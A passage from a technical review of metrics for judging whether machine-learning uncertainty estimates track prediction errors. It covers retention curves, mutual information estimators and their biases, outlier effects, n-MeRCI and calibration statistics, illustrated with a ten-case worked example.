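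The confidence curve also showed a fault that was not visible in a common calibration plot. For another data set, on the stability of perovskites, the curve dropped suddenly to zero among the smallest uncertainties because a cluster of predictions had errors below 0.00000001 but stated uncertainties of around 0.01. The earlier calibration plot used 15 groups, and one of them averaged this cluster with other cases. The cluster became visible with 30 groups, but a confidence curve needs no grouping.

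### Where the oracle is still useful

Pernot would reserve the oracle for scores meant to predict the size of each error. The error-predicting network of Wiederer and colleagues produces such a score, so its rejection ratio of 0.88 can fairly be read as close to the ideal.

Using the oracle to normalize the area is also harmless when comparing two uncertainty scores for the same predictions. Both scores have the same random and oracle areas, so dividing by the difference between those areas makes the result easier to read without changing which score ranks higher. However, even a correct standard deviation may reach a ratio of only 0.38, so it would be a mistake to read 0.4 as 40% of what a good one could achieve.

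Medical image segmentation shows why such a scale is useful. In *Novel Structural-Scale Uncertainty Measures and Error Retention Curves*, Molchanova, Raina and colleagues (2022) used an ensemble of five networks to mark multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. They replaced the most uncertain voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, with the correct labels and recalculated the Dice score. This score measures the overlap between the predicted and true lesions, so higher areas are better. Six uncertainty measures had areas between 98.37 and 98.53, close to the ideal of 99.89. Random ordering already scored 79.66, so the rejection ratios were lower, between 0.92 and 0.93.

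*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar curve for the same task. It measures the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1, so that lower values are better, as in the rest of the benchmark.

Whole lesions need a different rule, because there is no uncertainty value for a lesion the model missed. Molchanova and colleagues remove false lesions as they reject them, leave true ones in place and keep counting missed ones as errors. Under this rule, the ideal ordering had an area of only 0.432. Their best measure, based on how much a lesion's extent varied across the five networks, reached 0.427, which would look poor without the ideal value for comparison.

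## Mutual information between uncertainty and error

The mutual information between a model's uncertainty scores and its errors on a test set measures how much we learn about the errors from knowing the scores. Unlike Spearman correlation and retention curves, it doesn't assume that errors should rise with uncertainty, so it can detect relationships that those statistics miss. However, it is harder to estimate, and the same scores and errors can give very different values depending on the estimation method.

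### Two quantities with the same name

Error-uncertainty mutual information has one value for a whole test set or image. It is easy to confuse with disagreement mutual information, the uncertainty score described earlier, which has one value per prediction. Wimmer and colleagues note that Houlsby and colleagues proposed the disagreement version in 2011 for choosing training data.

Researchers also test disagreement mutual information against errors, as they do other uncertainty scores. In *A Quantitative Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Maps Applied to Multi-Class Segmentation*, Camarasa, Bos and colleagues (2021) used Monte Carlo dropout to outline the carotid artery in scans. They sorted the voxels by each of six uncertainty measures and checked which voxels the network had misclassified. Disagreement mutual information and the entropy of the average prediction did better than the other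 four measures. In *GRC-ProbNet*, Shah, Todd and colleagues (2026) found that, on heart scans, the disagreement among five networks correlated less strongly with the map of errors (0.41) than entropy did (0.52).

*A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) adds to the confusion by listing disagreement mutual information as a metric for uncertainty quality. A high value means that the model is uncertain, but not that its uncertainty is justified.

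### Computing it on the ten cases

If $U$ is the uncertainty score and $E$ the error, and both fall into groups, their mutual information is

$$I(U;E)=\sum_{u,e}p(u,e)\,\log\frac{p(u,e)}{p(u)\,p(e)}.$$

$p(u,e)$ is the share of cases in both uncertainty group $u$ and error group $e$, while $p(u)$ and $p(e)$ are the shares in each group separately. If uncertainty and error are independent, $p(u,e)$ equals $p(u)\,p(e)$ for every pair of groups, so every logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum.

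If we split the uncertainties and the errors for the ten test cases at their medians, models A and B give the same table.

| | Error of 5 or less | Error of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Five least uncertain cases | 4 | 1 |
| Five most uncertain cases | 1 | 4 |

Each row and column contains half the cases, so unrelated variables would put a share of 0.25 in each cell. The actual shares are 0.4 and 0.1, which gives

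$$I = 0.8\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25}=0.28\text{ bits}.$$

The two models tie even though their rejection ratios were 0.93 and 0.16. Each has one large error among its five least uncertain cases, and the median split treats these errors alike even though model A's is 6 and model B's is 55.

### Relations that are not monotone

Suppose a model's error is 10 when its uncertainty is very low or very high, and 1 in between. This could happen if the model is overconfident on some unfamiliar inputs. If half of the inputs are in the middle and a quarter are at each end, the Spearman coefficient is 0. The mutual information is 1 bit, because the uncertainty determines the error exactly.

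Mutual information also works with signed errors. When the uncertainties are correct, each error is a random draw with the stated standard deviation. Positive and negative errors tend to cancel, so the ordinary correlation between uncertainty and signed error is 0. The mutual information is still above 0 because a higher uncertainty makes large errors of either sign more likely.

Signed and absolute errors have the same mutual information with the uncertainty if positive and negative errors are equally likely at every size and every uncertainty. Otherwise, the two values can differ a lot. Suppose a model's predictions are 3 too high on the half of the cases it is more certain about, and 3 too low on the other half. The absolute errors are all 3, so their mutual information with the uncertainty is 0, but for the signed errors it is 1 bit. The signed version then detects a bias that someone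 could correct, but it can't be used to tell which predictions are worse.

### No direction and no fixed maximum

Mutual information captures any kind of dependence, so a positive value shows that the uncertainty scores contain information about the errors but not whether errors rise or fall with uncertainty. Reversing model A's scores would swap the rows of its table and leave the result at 0.28 bits, but a reviewer who then checked the most uncertain predictions would mostly find small errors. Someone who wants to use the scores therefore also needs to know the direction of the relationship, and the sign of the Spearman coefficient is a simple check.

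The maximum mutual information depends on the data. It is 1 bit when the errors fall into two equal groups and about 3.3 bits when they fall into ten equal groups. For continuous variables there is no limit, because a score that determined the error exactly would have infinite mutual information with it.

In segmentation, each pixel is either right or wrong, so the mutual information can't exceed the binary entropy of the error rate. This limit is 0.08 bits if 1% of the pixels are wrong, 0.29 bits if 5% are, and 0.47 bits if 10% are. A value of 0.08 bits is therefore the maximum for an image with 1% of its pixels wrong, but only about a sixth of the maximum for an image with 10% wrong.

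### Rescaling changes the estimate

In theory, a one-to-one rescaling of the scores or the errors doesn't change their mutual information, so standard deviations, variances and their logarithms all give the same value. But estimates from a limited number of cases can change considerably, as the table below shows for the ten cases. Its first three rows split the uncertainties at the median, and the last row puts them into five groups of two.

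| Grouping of the absolute errors | Model A (bits) | Model B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, split at the median | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Two groups of equal width | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Two groups of equal width, after taking logarithms | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Five groups of two cases | 1.32 | 1.72 |

If the errors are split into two groups of equal width, the boundary is at 28 and only the error of 55 falls in the upper group. That case is among model A's uncertain cases and model B's certain ones, but both models have the same mutual information because it doesn't measure whether uncertainty rises or falls with error. Taking logarithms of the errors before splitting them moves the boundary to 7.4, so the errors of 8, 9 and 55 count as large. All three are among model A's uncertain cases.

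When the ten cases are split into five groups of two, model B has the higher mutual information. Model A's 1.32 bits is the lowest value possible with this grouping. Randomly shuffled scores average 1.43 bits, so model A appears to do worse than chance, although its Spearman coefficient is 0.76. Ten cases are far too few for five groups.

Rescaling the values doesn't change groups with equal numbers of cases, because these groups depend only on the order of the values. The number of groups still matters, because too few hide part of the relation and too many make chance patterns look like information.

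### Why histograms overestimate

Estimating mutual information from a table of counts is often called the histogram or plug-in method. The estimate is almost never exactly 0 for unrelated variables, because chance makes the counts uneven and any unevenness adds to it. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the approximate size of this bias. For a table with $r$ rows, $s$ columns and $N$ cases, it is

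$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2N}\text{ nats}.$$

Subtracting this amount is a long-established correction. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012), which is about comparing the dependence of different pairs of variables fairly, uses the same form. Such comparisons need the correction because a score with more groups has a larger bias, which alone can make it look more informative.

The bias can exceed the true mutual information. In Bâ's example of three age groups of drivers and four levels of insurance claim, the true value is 0.0097 nats. With 100 drivers, the bias is about 0.03 nats, three times the true value.

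The correction works poorly when the table has too many cells for the data. In *Consistent distribution-free K-sample and independence tests for univariate random variables* (2014), a 15-by-15 table gave an average corrected estimate of 0.32 from 300 cases, when the true value was 0.18. With 1,000 cases, the average was 0.19.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports bias-corrected estimates of mutual information as low as −3.17 bits in sparsely filled tables, although mutual information cannot be negative. The uncorrected estimates for such tables varied by only 0.025 bits between training runs, compared with 0.148 bits for well-filled tables. Getting similar values from repeated runs therefore does not rule out bias.

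Bâ also describes a test for whether two variables are related. If they are unrelated and the sample is large, $2N$ times the estimate in nats follows a chi-square distribution with $(r-1)(s-1)$ degrees of freedom. For the median split of the ten cases, this gives $20\times0.193=3.85$, just above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

With only ten cases, however, the approximation is misleading. If we shuffle the scores among the cases, 21% of the arrangements give at least 0.28 bits, and the average over all arrangements is 0.09 bits. Shuffling is therefore safer for small samples, and it works for any estimator.

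### Estimating from nearest neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, avoid a fixed grid by using the distances between cases. To apply their method here, plot each case as a point, with its uncertainty on the horizontal axis and its error on the vertical axis. Around each point, draw the smallest square, centred on the point, that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour. Then count the other points in the vertical strip as wide as the square, $n_x$, and in the horizontal strip as tall as the square, $n_y$. The estimate in nats is

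$$\hat I=\psi(k)+\psi(N)-\big\langle\psi(n_x+1)+\psi(n_y+1)\big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over all points and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

The estimate depends on how many points fall in the strips. Suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly over a square and the two variables are unrelated. A smaller square that contains three neighbours then has about $\sqrt{3\times1000}\approx55$ points in each strip. If the variables are related, the points crowd together, so an even smaller square contains three neighbours. Its strips contain fewer points, which raises the estimate.

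Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimate averaged 0, within statistical error, in every test they ran with unrelated variables, but they had no proof that this always holds. They recommend a $k$ between 2 and 4 for most purposes, because a small $k$ makes the estimate noisier and a large one makes it more biased. If the goal is only to test whether two variables are related, $k$ can be as large as half the number of cases.

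In practice, the method still depends on the scale of the variables. It failed on one very skewed distribution but gave excellent results after Kraskov and colleagues took logarithms of both variables. Absolute errors and uncertainties are usually skewed too, so it is sensible to take their logarithms first.

Repeated values can also seriously bias nearest-neighbour estimates, because the distance to a neighbour may be zero (*Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions*, 2024). This matters for scores such as those from Saran and colleagues' last-layer dropout, almost 10% of which were exactly zero. The zeros also have no logarithm. One solution is to replace the values with their ranks and add a tiny amount of random noise to break ties, which worked in Kraskov and colleagues' tests.

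Pixel errors that are only 0 or 1 violate the method's assumption that both variables are continuous. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) develops a nearest-neighbour method for such mixtures. With millions of pixels, a histogram with two rows for the error and a moderate number of columns for the uncertainty is simpler and has little bias.

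### Learned estimators

A neural network can also learn to estimate mutual information. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 625,000 simulated data sets with known mutual information, each containing 10 to 500 cases. Compared with Kraskov's method, its mean squared error was roughly a tenth as large on families of distributions included in its training and about a fifth as large on new families. A second version of the network returns an interval for the estimate.

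These results may not carry over to testing uncertainty. The advantage over Kraskov's method was greatest when each variable consisted of many numbers and there were few cases, but an error and an uncertainty are each a single number. The new families also came from the same software as the training data. Gritsai and colleagues warn that discrete or highly structured data could be difficult for the network, and that its estimates are not guaranteed to approach the true value as the sample grows. Testing the network on simulated errors with a known relation to the uncertainties would be a good check before using it on real errors.

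### Converting a correlation

For two variables that jointly follow a normal distribution, the correlation $r$ determines the mutual information:

$$I=-\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2)\text{ nats}.$$

A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to 0.05 nats of mutual information, 0.5 to 0.14 nats, and 0.9 to 0.83 nats, so a value that looks small can represent a moderate correlation. Solving for $r$ gives $r = \sqrt{1-e^{-2I}}$, so the 0.19 nats (0.28 bits) from the ten cases corresponds to a correlation of 0.57.

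Uncertainties and errors do not usually follow a joint normal distribution, even after rescaling, because a higher uncertainty makes large errors more likely but still allows small ones. For example, correct uncertainties that are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 have an expected Spearman coefficient of 0.31. A joint normal distribution with that coefficient would have about 0.055 nats of mutual information, but the actual value is 0.074 nats.

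### The value to expect from a correct uncertainty

We can calculate such values from the model in which each error is a normal draw with standard deviation $u$. The absolute error is then $u|Z|$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, so

$$\ln|E|=\ln u+\ln|Z|.$$

Mutual information is the entropy of one variable minus the entropy that remains once we know the other. For a continuous variable with density $f$, entropy is $-\int f\ln f$, which grows as the values spread out. Taking logarithms of the errors leaves the mutual information unchanged. Once we know $u$, the only randomness left in $\ln|E|$ is $\ln|Z|$, because $\ln u$ just shifts it by a constant, and shifting a variable does not change its entropy. The reference value is therefore

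$$I_{\text{ref}}=h(\ln|E|)-h(\ln|Z|),$$

where $h$ is the entropy and $h(\ln|Z|)$ is about 1.36 nats. Numerical integration gives the following values for the same spreads as in the Spearman section.

| Correct uncertainties, spread evenly | Reference in nats | Reference in bits |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| From 1 to 10 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| From 0 to 10 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

No score calculated without the errors can have higher mutual information with them than the true standard deviations do. The values in the table are therefore upper limits when the errors are normal and the true standard deviations have these spreads. A model that reaches 0.1 bits on a test set matching the first row has done about as well as possible.

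These small values make bias a serious problem. A table with ten rows, ten columns and 500 cases has a bias of about 0.08 nats, so uninformative scores would get a higher estimate on average than the 0.07 nats that correct uncertainties between 0.5 and 1.5 really provide. With 5,000 cases, the bias falls to 0.008 nats.

The simulation that Rasmussen and colleagues used for Spearman correlation can account for this bias, provided the simulated errors go through the same estimator with the same settings as the real ones. The simulated and observed values then have a similar bias. As with Spearman correlation, the reference value depends on the assumed shape of the error distribution.

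This comparison tests calibration only partly. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten changes neither the observed value nor the reference, because adding a constant to $\ln|E|$ leaves its entropy unchanged. But exaggerating the ratios between uncertainties raises the reference, so if a model's uncertainties are in the right order but spread too widely, the observed value will be below the reference.

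### CRISP and uncertainty maps

*CRISP* (Judge, Bernard and colleagues, 2022) proposed mutual information as a test of uncertainty maps in medical image segmentation. An uncertainty map gives each pixel a score, and an error map shows which pixels the model got wrong. An earlier test marked all pixels above some uncertainty threshold and measured their overlap with the wrong pixels. Judge and colleagues wanted to avoid the threshold because it discards differences between scores on the same side. Tan and colleagues have also used mutual information in work on radiotherapy doses.

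The paper's own uncertainty method, also called CRISP, learns which organ outlines go with which images. For a new image, it retrieves the best-fitting outlines from the training data and compares them with the model's segmentation. Pixels where they differ get a high uncertainty. The paper also tests a deliberately naive method, Edge, which marks a border five pixels wide around the predicted organ.

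Judge and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the two maps for each image, then averaged the values, weighting each image by its number of wrong pixels. An image with 900 wrong pixels therefore counts nine times as much as one with 100. This weighting makes sense because an image without errors has a mutual information of 0 however good its uncertainty map is, but a few bad segmentations can dominate the result. Images with more errors also usually have a higher maximum possible mutual information, so values are hard to compare between models that produce different segmentations.

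In the lung test, the networks trained on one set of chest X-rays and segmented the lungs in another. The four methods below rated the same kind of segmentation network. ConfidNet learns to predict its confidence in each pixel.

| Method | Correlation with segmentation quality | Mutual information with pixel errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Edge | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| ConfidNet | 0.69 | 0.01 |
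| CRISP | 0.83 | 0.11 |

Entropy has a higher correlation than CRISP (0.89 versus 0.83) but lower mutual information (0.02 versus 0.11). The rankings differ because the correlation compares whole images, while the mutual information compares pixels. For the correlation, Judge and colleagues summed the uncertainty in each image, divided it by the number of pixels in the organ and compared the result with the image's Dice score. Entropy was therefore better at showing which X-rays had poor segmentations, while CRISP was better at showing where the errors were.

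The two results can differ even more. If every pixel in an image had the same uncertainty, and that value was higher for worse segmentations, uncertainty could correlate perfectly with error across images, but the mutual information within each image would be 0. A reviewer needs the image-level result to choose which scans to check and the pixel-level result to correct part of an outline.

The naive method, Edge, also shows how much of the pixel-level information can come from knowing that errors tend to be near borders. On one set of heart scans, Edge and CRISP both reached 0.06. On another, CRISP reached 0.20, compared with 0.05 for Edge and 0.02 for entropy, so CRISP's advantage over Edge depends on the data. The main text omits the estimator, the number of groups and the unit, so a value of 0.11 cannot be compared with values from other studies.

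One of the paper's explanations also conflicts with the theory. LCE, a method that learns its own confidence, had higher mutual information than Monte Carlo dropout, which Judge and colleagues attribute to slight underconfidence. Lowering every confidence by a one-to-one rule could not raise the true mutual information, although it could change an estimate that groups confidences into bins of equal width. Their observation that LCE marks wide areas around the border as uncertain is a more likely explanation, because these areas cover errors that a thin line would miss.

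### What a paper needs to report

Readers can use a mutual information value only if they know which estimator produced it. For a histogram, they need to know the number of groups and whether the groups have equal widths or equal numbers of cases. For Kraskov's method, they need to know $k$ and any transformation of the data. They also need the unit, because 0.11 bits and 0.07 nats are about the same amount, and the sample size, because the bias depends on it.

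The paper should also report the average mutual information after shuffling the scores among the cases, using the same settings. For example, it might report 0.12 bits from 5,000 cases, with uncertainty and error each split into ten groups of equal size, and a shuffled average of 0.01 bits. Readers would then know that chance accounts for little of the result. With 500 cases, the shuffled average would be about 0.12 bits, so the same result would be no evidence that the uncertainty tracks the errors.

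For images, the paper also needs to state whether it calculated mutual information within each image or over all pixels together, and how it weighted the images. Shuffling individual pixels is too easy a test, because wrong pixels occur in clusters and neighbouring pixels have similar uncertainties. Pairing each uncertainty map with the error map of a different image keeps those clusters intact, and a border map like Edge is a harder baseline.

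## When a few errors are very large

In the ten-case example, the error of 55 largely determines which model looks better. Test sets with thousands of cases can have the same problem, because the errors of regression models often have a long tail of large values. Statistics differ in how much that tail affects them, from hardly at all to almost entirely.

### Why errors are skewed even when the model is right

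Taking absolute values is enough to make normally distributed errors skewed. The signed errors are symmetrical around zero, but dropping the sign folds the negative half onto the positive half, which leaves many small values and a tail on one side. If the standard deviation is 1, the mean absolute error is 0.80 and the median absolute error is 0.67.

Mixing easy and hard cases makes the tail longer. Suppose 90% of cases have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the other 10% have errors with a standard deviation of 10, and the model predicts both standard deviations correctly. The mean absolute error is then 1.52, about twice the median of 0.75. The hard cases account for 53% of the total absolute error and 92% of the total squared error.

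In *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, Pernot (2024) describes such errors as a scale mixture. The Student-t distribution from evidential regression is one such mixture.

A long tail of errors is therefore not evidence that the uncertainties are wrong. Dividing each error by its stated uncertainty gives a z-score, which is more informative. In the mixture above, this removes the extra tail, because an error of 20 on a hard case becomes a z-score of 2. If the z-scores still have a long tail, either some uncertainties are much too small or the errors around each prediction are not normally distributed.

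### Measuring the skew

The usual skewness coefficient averages cubed deviations from the mean, so one extreme case can determine it. Pernot uses an index by Groeneveld and Meeden instead:

$$\beta_{GM}=\frac{\text{mean}-\text{median}}{\text{mean absolute deviation from the median}}.$$

The index lies between −1 and 1, and positive values mean a longer tail on the right, as *An investigation on the skewness patterns and fractal nature of research productivity* (2018) explains. The ten errors have a mean of 10 and a median of 5.5, and their average distance from the median is 7, so their index is (10 − 5.5)/7 = 0.64. Without the error of 55, the index is 0. Raising that error to 5,500 would bring the index to 0.995, so an outlier can change the index a lot but can't push it past 1.

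Pernot applies the index to squared errors, which are more skewed. The index is about 0.64 for the squares of normal errors with a single spread and 0.94 for the squares of the ten errors.

### Deleting the largest error

The table shows how each statistic changes when we delete the case with an error of 55 and rerank the other nine. We calculate the Pearson correlation using the uncertainty ranks as scores. For both versions of mutual information, we split the uncertainties at the median, putting the middle case in the lower group when there are nine.

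| Statistic | A, all ten | A, without 55 | B, all ten | B, without 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Rejection ratio, absolute errors | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Rejection ratio, squared errors | 0.99 | 0.69 | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| Normalised AUSE (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Mutual information, errors split at the median (bits) | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
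| Mutual information, errors in groups of equal width (bits) | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

With all ten cases, model A scores better on the Pearson correlation, both rejection ratios and AUSE. Without the largest error, model B scores better on every measure, because it orders the other nine cases perfectly. B has the better Spearman correlation either way, and that measure changes the least when the error is removed. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues call AUSE more robust than either correlation, but it can't be more robust to outliers in general, because it averages the raw errors.

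The Pearson correlation is even less reliable when the scores also contain an outlier. If model A had given its most uncertain case a score of 50 instead of 10, its Pearson correlation would be 0.99. It would still be 0.94 if the other nine cases were in exactly the reverse of the correct order. *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated* (Luo et al., 2019), a paper on aligning medical images, uses Spearman partly because the coefficient depends on an outlier's rank and not on its size. *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes* (De Winter, Gosling and Potter, 2024) also favors Spearman for heavy-tailed data. In its heavy-tailed survey data, a sample's Spearman coefficient was often closer than its Pearson coefficient to the Pearson correlation of the whole population.

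Squaring the errors gives the error of 55 a 91% share of the total, so the curve mostly shows where that one case ranks. Squared errors are still useful for testing calibration, because with them the shape of the error distribution affects only the width of the band around Pernot's reference curve. In Pernot's 2023 primer, the curve for a simulated data set with correct uncertainties and Student-t errors fell outside a band based on normal errors, but inside the band once it was based on the Student-t distribution.

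Outliers also affect estimates of mutual information. With two groups of errors of equal width, deleting the largest error moves the boundary between them from 28 to 5. The nearest-neighbour method of Kraskov and colleagues also performs poorly on data with long tails. *Estimation and Confidence Intervals for Mutual Information* (2024) tested it on simulated pairs of variables after cubing both, which lengthens the tails without changing the true mutual information. The estimates were still clearly biased with 100,000 cases. They were much better when cube roots were taken instead. *Beyond Normal* (2023) found that Student-t data remained difficult even after a transformation that shortened the tails, and describes accurate estimation for long-tailed data as an open problem.

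### What a bootstrap can reveal

Bootstrapping samples with replacement, so a resample of ten cases omits any given case with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. It contains the case once 39% of the time, twice 19% of the time and at least three times 7% of the time.

For model B, the area under the replacement curve (R-AUC) averages 1.8 in bootstrap resamples without the error of 55. It averages 4.6 with one copy of that error, 7.4 with two and 10.0 with three. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 1 to 11, so wide that we learn very little about the model from it. The comparison with model A also depends on this one error. B's area is never larger than A's in resamples without it, but A's is usually smaller in resamples that include it.

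A larger test set doesn't solve this if one error still dominates, because a bootstrap resample of 1,000 cases omits any given case 37% of the time. If the cases come in groups, such as the voxels of one patient, the bootstrap needs to resample whole groups instead of individual cases.

A bootstrap also can't produce an error larger than the largest in the test set. Testing model B on only the other nine cases would give a narrow interval, with no sign that errors of 55 are possible.

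### Ranks, logarithms and caps

Spearman correlation uses ranks, which limits the influence of any one case but ignores the size of the errors. Model B has a high Spearman coefficient despite assigning low uncertainty to a large error, a problem that *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* warns about.

Taking logarithms keeps some information about size. The rejection ratio computed on the logarithms of the ten errors is 0.78 for model A and 0.61 for model B, so A still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. However, logarithms give small errors more influence. A drop from 0.01 to 0.001 counts as much as a drop from 10 to 1, though the first may make no practical difference. Errors of exactly zero have no logarithm, and in one data set that Pernot examined, on the band gaps of materials, 3,070 of the 30,150 errors were exactly zero.

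Capping treats every error above some limit as equal to the limit. With a cap of 20, the rejection ratios are 0.84 for A and 0.49 for B. With a cap of 10, they are 0.76 and 0.82, so the choice of cap determines which one scores higher. Capping makes sense if harm stops growing beyond some error size. For example, a failed experiment may do the same harm whether the prediction was off by 20 or by 55.

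A related approach is to label errors above a threshold as large and test how well the uncertainty detects them. *Evidential Deep Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2024) reports AUROC for this test alongside Spearman correlation. With a threshold of 10, only the error of 55 is large, and AUROC is 1.00 for model A and 0.44 for model B. With a threshold of 5, AUROC is 0.84 for A and 0.96 for B. The threshold needs a practical justification, and a result based on one large error is very uncertain.

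### Curves based on the median

Tan and colleagues found that their errors in predicting radiation doses were quite skewed, so they plotted the median error instead of the mean. For each uncertainty threshold, they took the median error of all predictions with uncertainty below it. If uncertainty tracks error, this curve should rise with the threshold.

The median is stable because it does not depend on how far the largest errors lie from the rest, but for the same reason it can miss a serious failure. The table shows the median error among the least uncertain predictions in the ten-case example.

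| Cases kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Model B | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Oracle | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 |

Model B's curve is identical to the oracle's, even though one of its five most confident predictions has an error of 55. In radiotherapy, a safety reviewer may want to find just this kind of error, such as a rare but large one in the dose to a sensitive organ.

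Tan and colleagues also divided the thresholds and the median errors by their maximum values to compare methods whose uncertainties had different ranges. A few extreme uncertainties can then compress most of a curve towards the left, so its shape depends partly on those few values.

A retention curve could plot a high percentile of the errors at each point instead of the mean, which would show more of the tail. *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods* (2020) recommends reporting the 95th percentile of absolute errors, which a new prediction's error has a 5% chance of exceeding if the test set is representative. Estimating this percentile takes many cases, because when 100 predictions remain, only five have errors above it.

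### The n-MeRCI score

Moukari, Simon and colleagues (2019), in *n-MeRCI*, proposed a score with an explicit allowance for outliers. It first multiplies all the uncertainties $\sigma_i$ by a common factor $\lambda^\alpha$, the smallest that makes them at least as large as the absolute errors in $\alpha$% of cases. This factor is the $\alpha$-th percentile of the ratios $|E_i|/\sigma_i$. The score is then

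$$\text{n-MeRCI}^\alpha=\frac{\frac1N\sum_i\lambda^\alpha\sigma_i-\text{MAE}}{Q_\alpha-\text{MAE}},$$

where MAE is the mean absolute error and $Q_\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-th percentile of the absolute errors. Lower values are better. A score of 0 means that the uncertainties match the errors exactly, and a constant uncertainty scores 1. The overall scale of the uncertainties doesn't matter, but their relative sizes do, so the score uses more information than a ranking.

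Moukari and colleagues tested it on a toy problem with 20 training points from the curve $y=x^3$ plus noise. They shifted three of the points to make them outliers and set the percentile to 85% to match. Bagging, which trains several networks on different subsets of the data, scored 0.22. An ensemble of one network saved at successive stages of training scored 0.48, and Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.9, barely better than giving every point the same uncertainty. They describe the results as very noisy because there were so few points. In a later test on estimating depth from photographs, with the percentile at 95%, the training-stage ensemble scored best, at 0.11.

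They also write that a score of 0.5 means the uncertainties are on average twice as large as the oracle's. This is true only if $Q_\alpha$ is three times the MAE, because a score of 0.5 puts the average rescaled uncertainty halfway between the MAE and $Q_\alpha$. For normal errors that all have the same spread, the 95th percentile is about 2.5 times the MAE, so a score of 0.5 means about 1.7 times the oracle's average. For Laplace errors, which have heavier tails, the percentile is almost exactly three times the MAE, so the statement holds.

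Extreme outliers also cause a problem for the formula, because they raise the MAE but not the percentile. In the ten-case example, the 90th percentile of the errors is 9 but the MAE is 10, so the denominator is negative. Leaving the worst cases out of both quantities avoids this, and Moukari and colleagues removed the worst 5% of points in their depth experiment.

The choice of percentile can still decide the result. If the uncertainty scores are the numbers from 1 to 10, n-MeRCI over all ten cases is 0.45 for model A and 1.12 for model B. Without the case whose error is 55, it is 1.25 for A and 0.14 for B. The percentile should therefore be based on the known share of faulty reference values. If the outliers are real mistakes by the model, excluding them leaves out errors that the test should cover.

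### Heavy tails and calibration tests

Pernot's study of heavy tails compared two statistics that test whether uncertainties are the right size on average:

$$\text{RCE}=\frac{\sqrt{\langle u^2\rangle}-\sqrt{\langle E^2\rangle}}{\sqrt{\langle u^2\rangle}},\qquad \text{ZMS}=\left\langle\frac{E^2}{u^2}\right\rangle.$$

The angle brackets mean an average over the test set. The relative calibration error (RCE) should be 0, and the mean squared z-score (ZMS) should be 1. Both tests are derived from the same model, which treats errors as random draws, but they led to different conclusions on five of nine chemistry and materials data sets, which had between 2,040 and 13,885 cases each.

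The main reason was the tail of the uncertainties. A very large uncertainty can dominate the average of $u^2$ in RCE, but in ZMS it is in the denominator and makes its own term small. When Pernot gradually removed up to 10% of each set, starting with the cases with the largest uncertainties, ZMS stayed within its original confidence interval in all nine sets, while RCE left its interval in three.

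Heavy-tailed errors made tests using either statistic reject correct uncertainties too often. Pernot simulated data sets of 5,000 cases with correct uncertainties, 95% of which should pass a test based on bootstrapped 95% intervals. When only the uncertainties had heavy tails, ZMS passed as often as it should, but RCE passed less than 80% of the time in the worst case. When the errors around each prediction had heavy tails, both pass rates fell to as low as about 65% because the bootstrapped intervals were too narrow.

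From these simulations, Pernot derived approximate limits for the skewness index:

| Quantity | Limit for $\beta_{GM}$ | Unreliable above the limit | Sets above the limit, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared uncertainties | 0.6 | RCE | 4 |
| Squared errors | 0.8 | RCE | 5 |
| Squared z-scores | 0.8 | ZMS | 2 |

Results were similar for a later collection of 33 materials data sets. Only six were within the limits for both uncertainties and errors, and the two tests gave the same result for just 14. In one set, five outlying errors raised ZMS to about 820, but the set still passed because its confidence interval was so wide. Passing such a test is therefore not evidence of good calibration.

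*On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2024) suggests measuring the share of errors that lie within 1.96 stated uncertainties of zero. For Student-t errors with more than three degrees of freedom, this share is within half a percentage point of 95% when the uncertainties are correct, so the test hardly depends on the shape of the tail. The test left 10 of the 33 sets untestable, compared with 16 for ZMS. But it counts an error just outside the interval the same as an enormous one, and it works only near the 95% level.

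These studies tested calibration statistics, not Spearman correlation, retention curves or mutual information, so the limits of 0.6 and 0.8 don't show when a ranking statistic becomes unreliable. Squared-error retention curves probably have similar problems because they also average squared errors, but that is an inference from the formulas.

### How heavy tails change the Spearman value to expect

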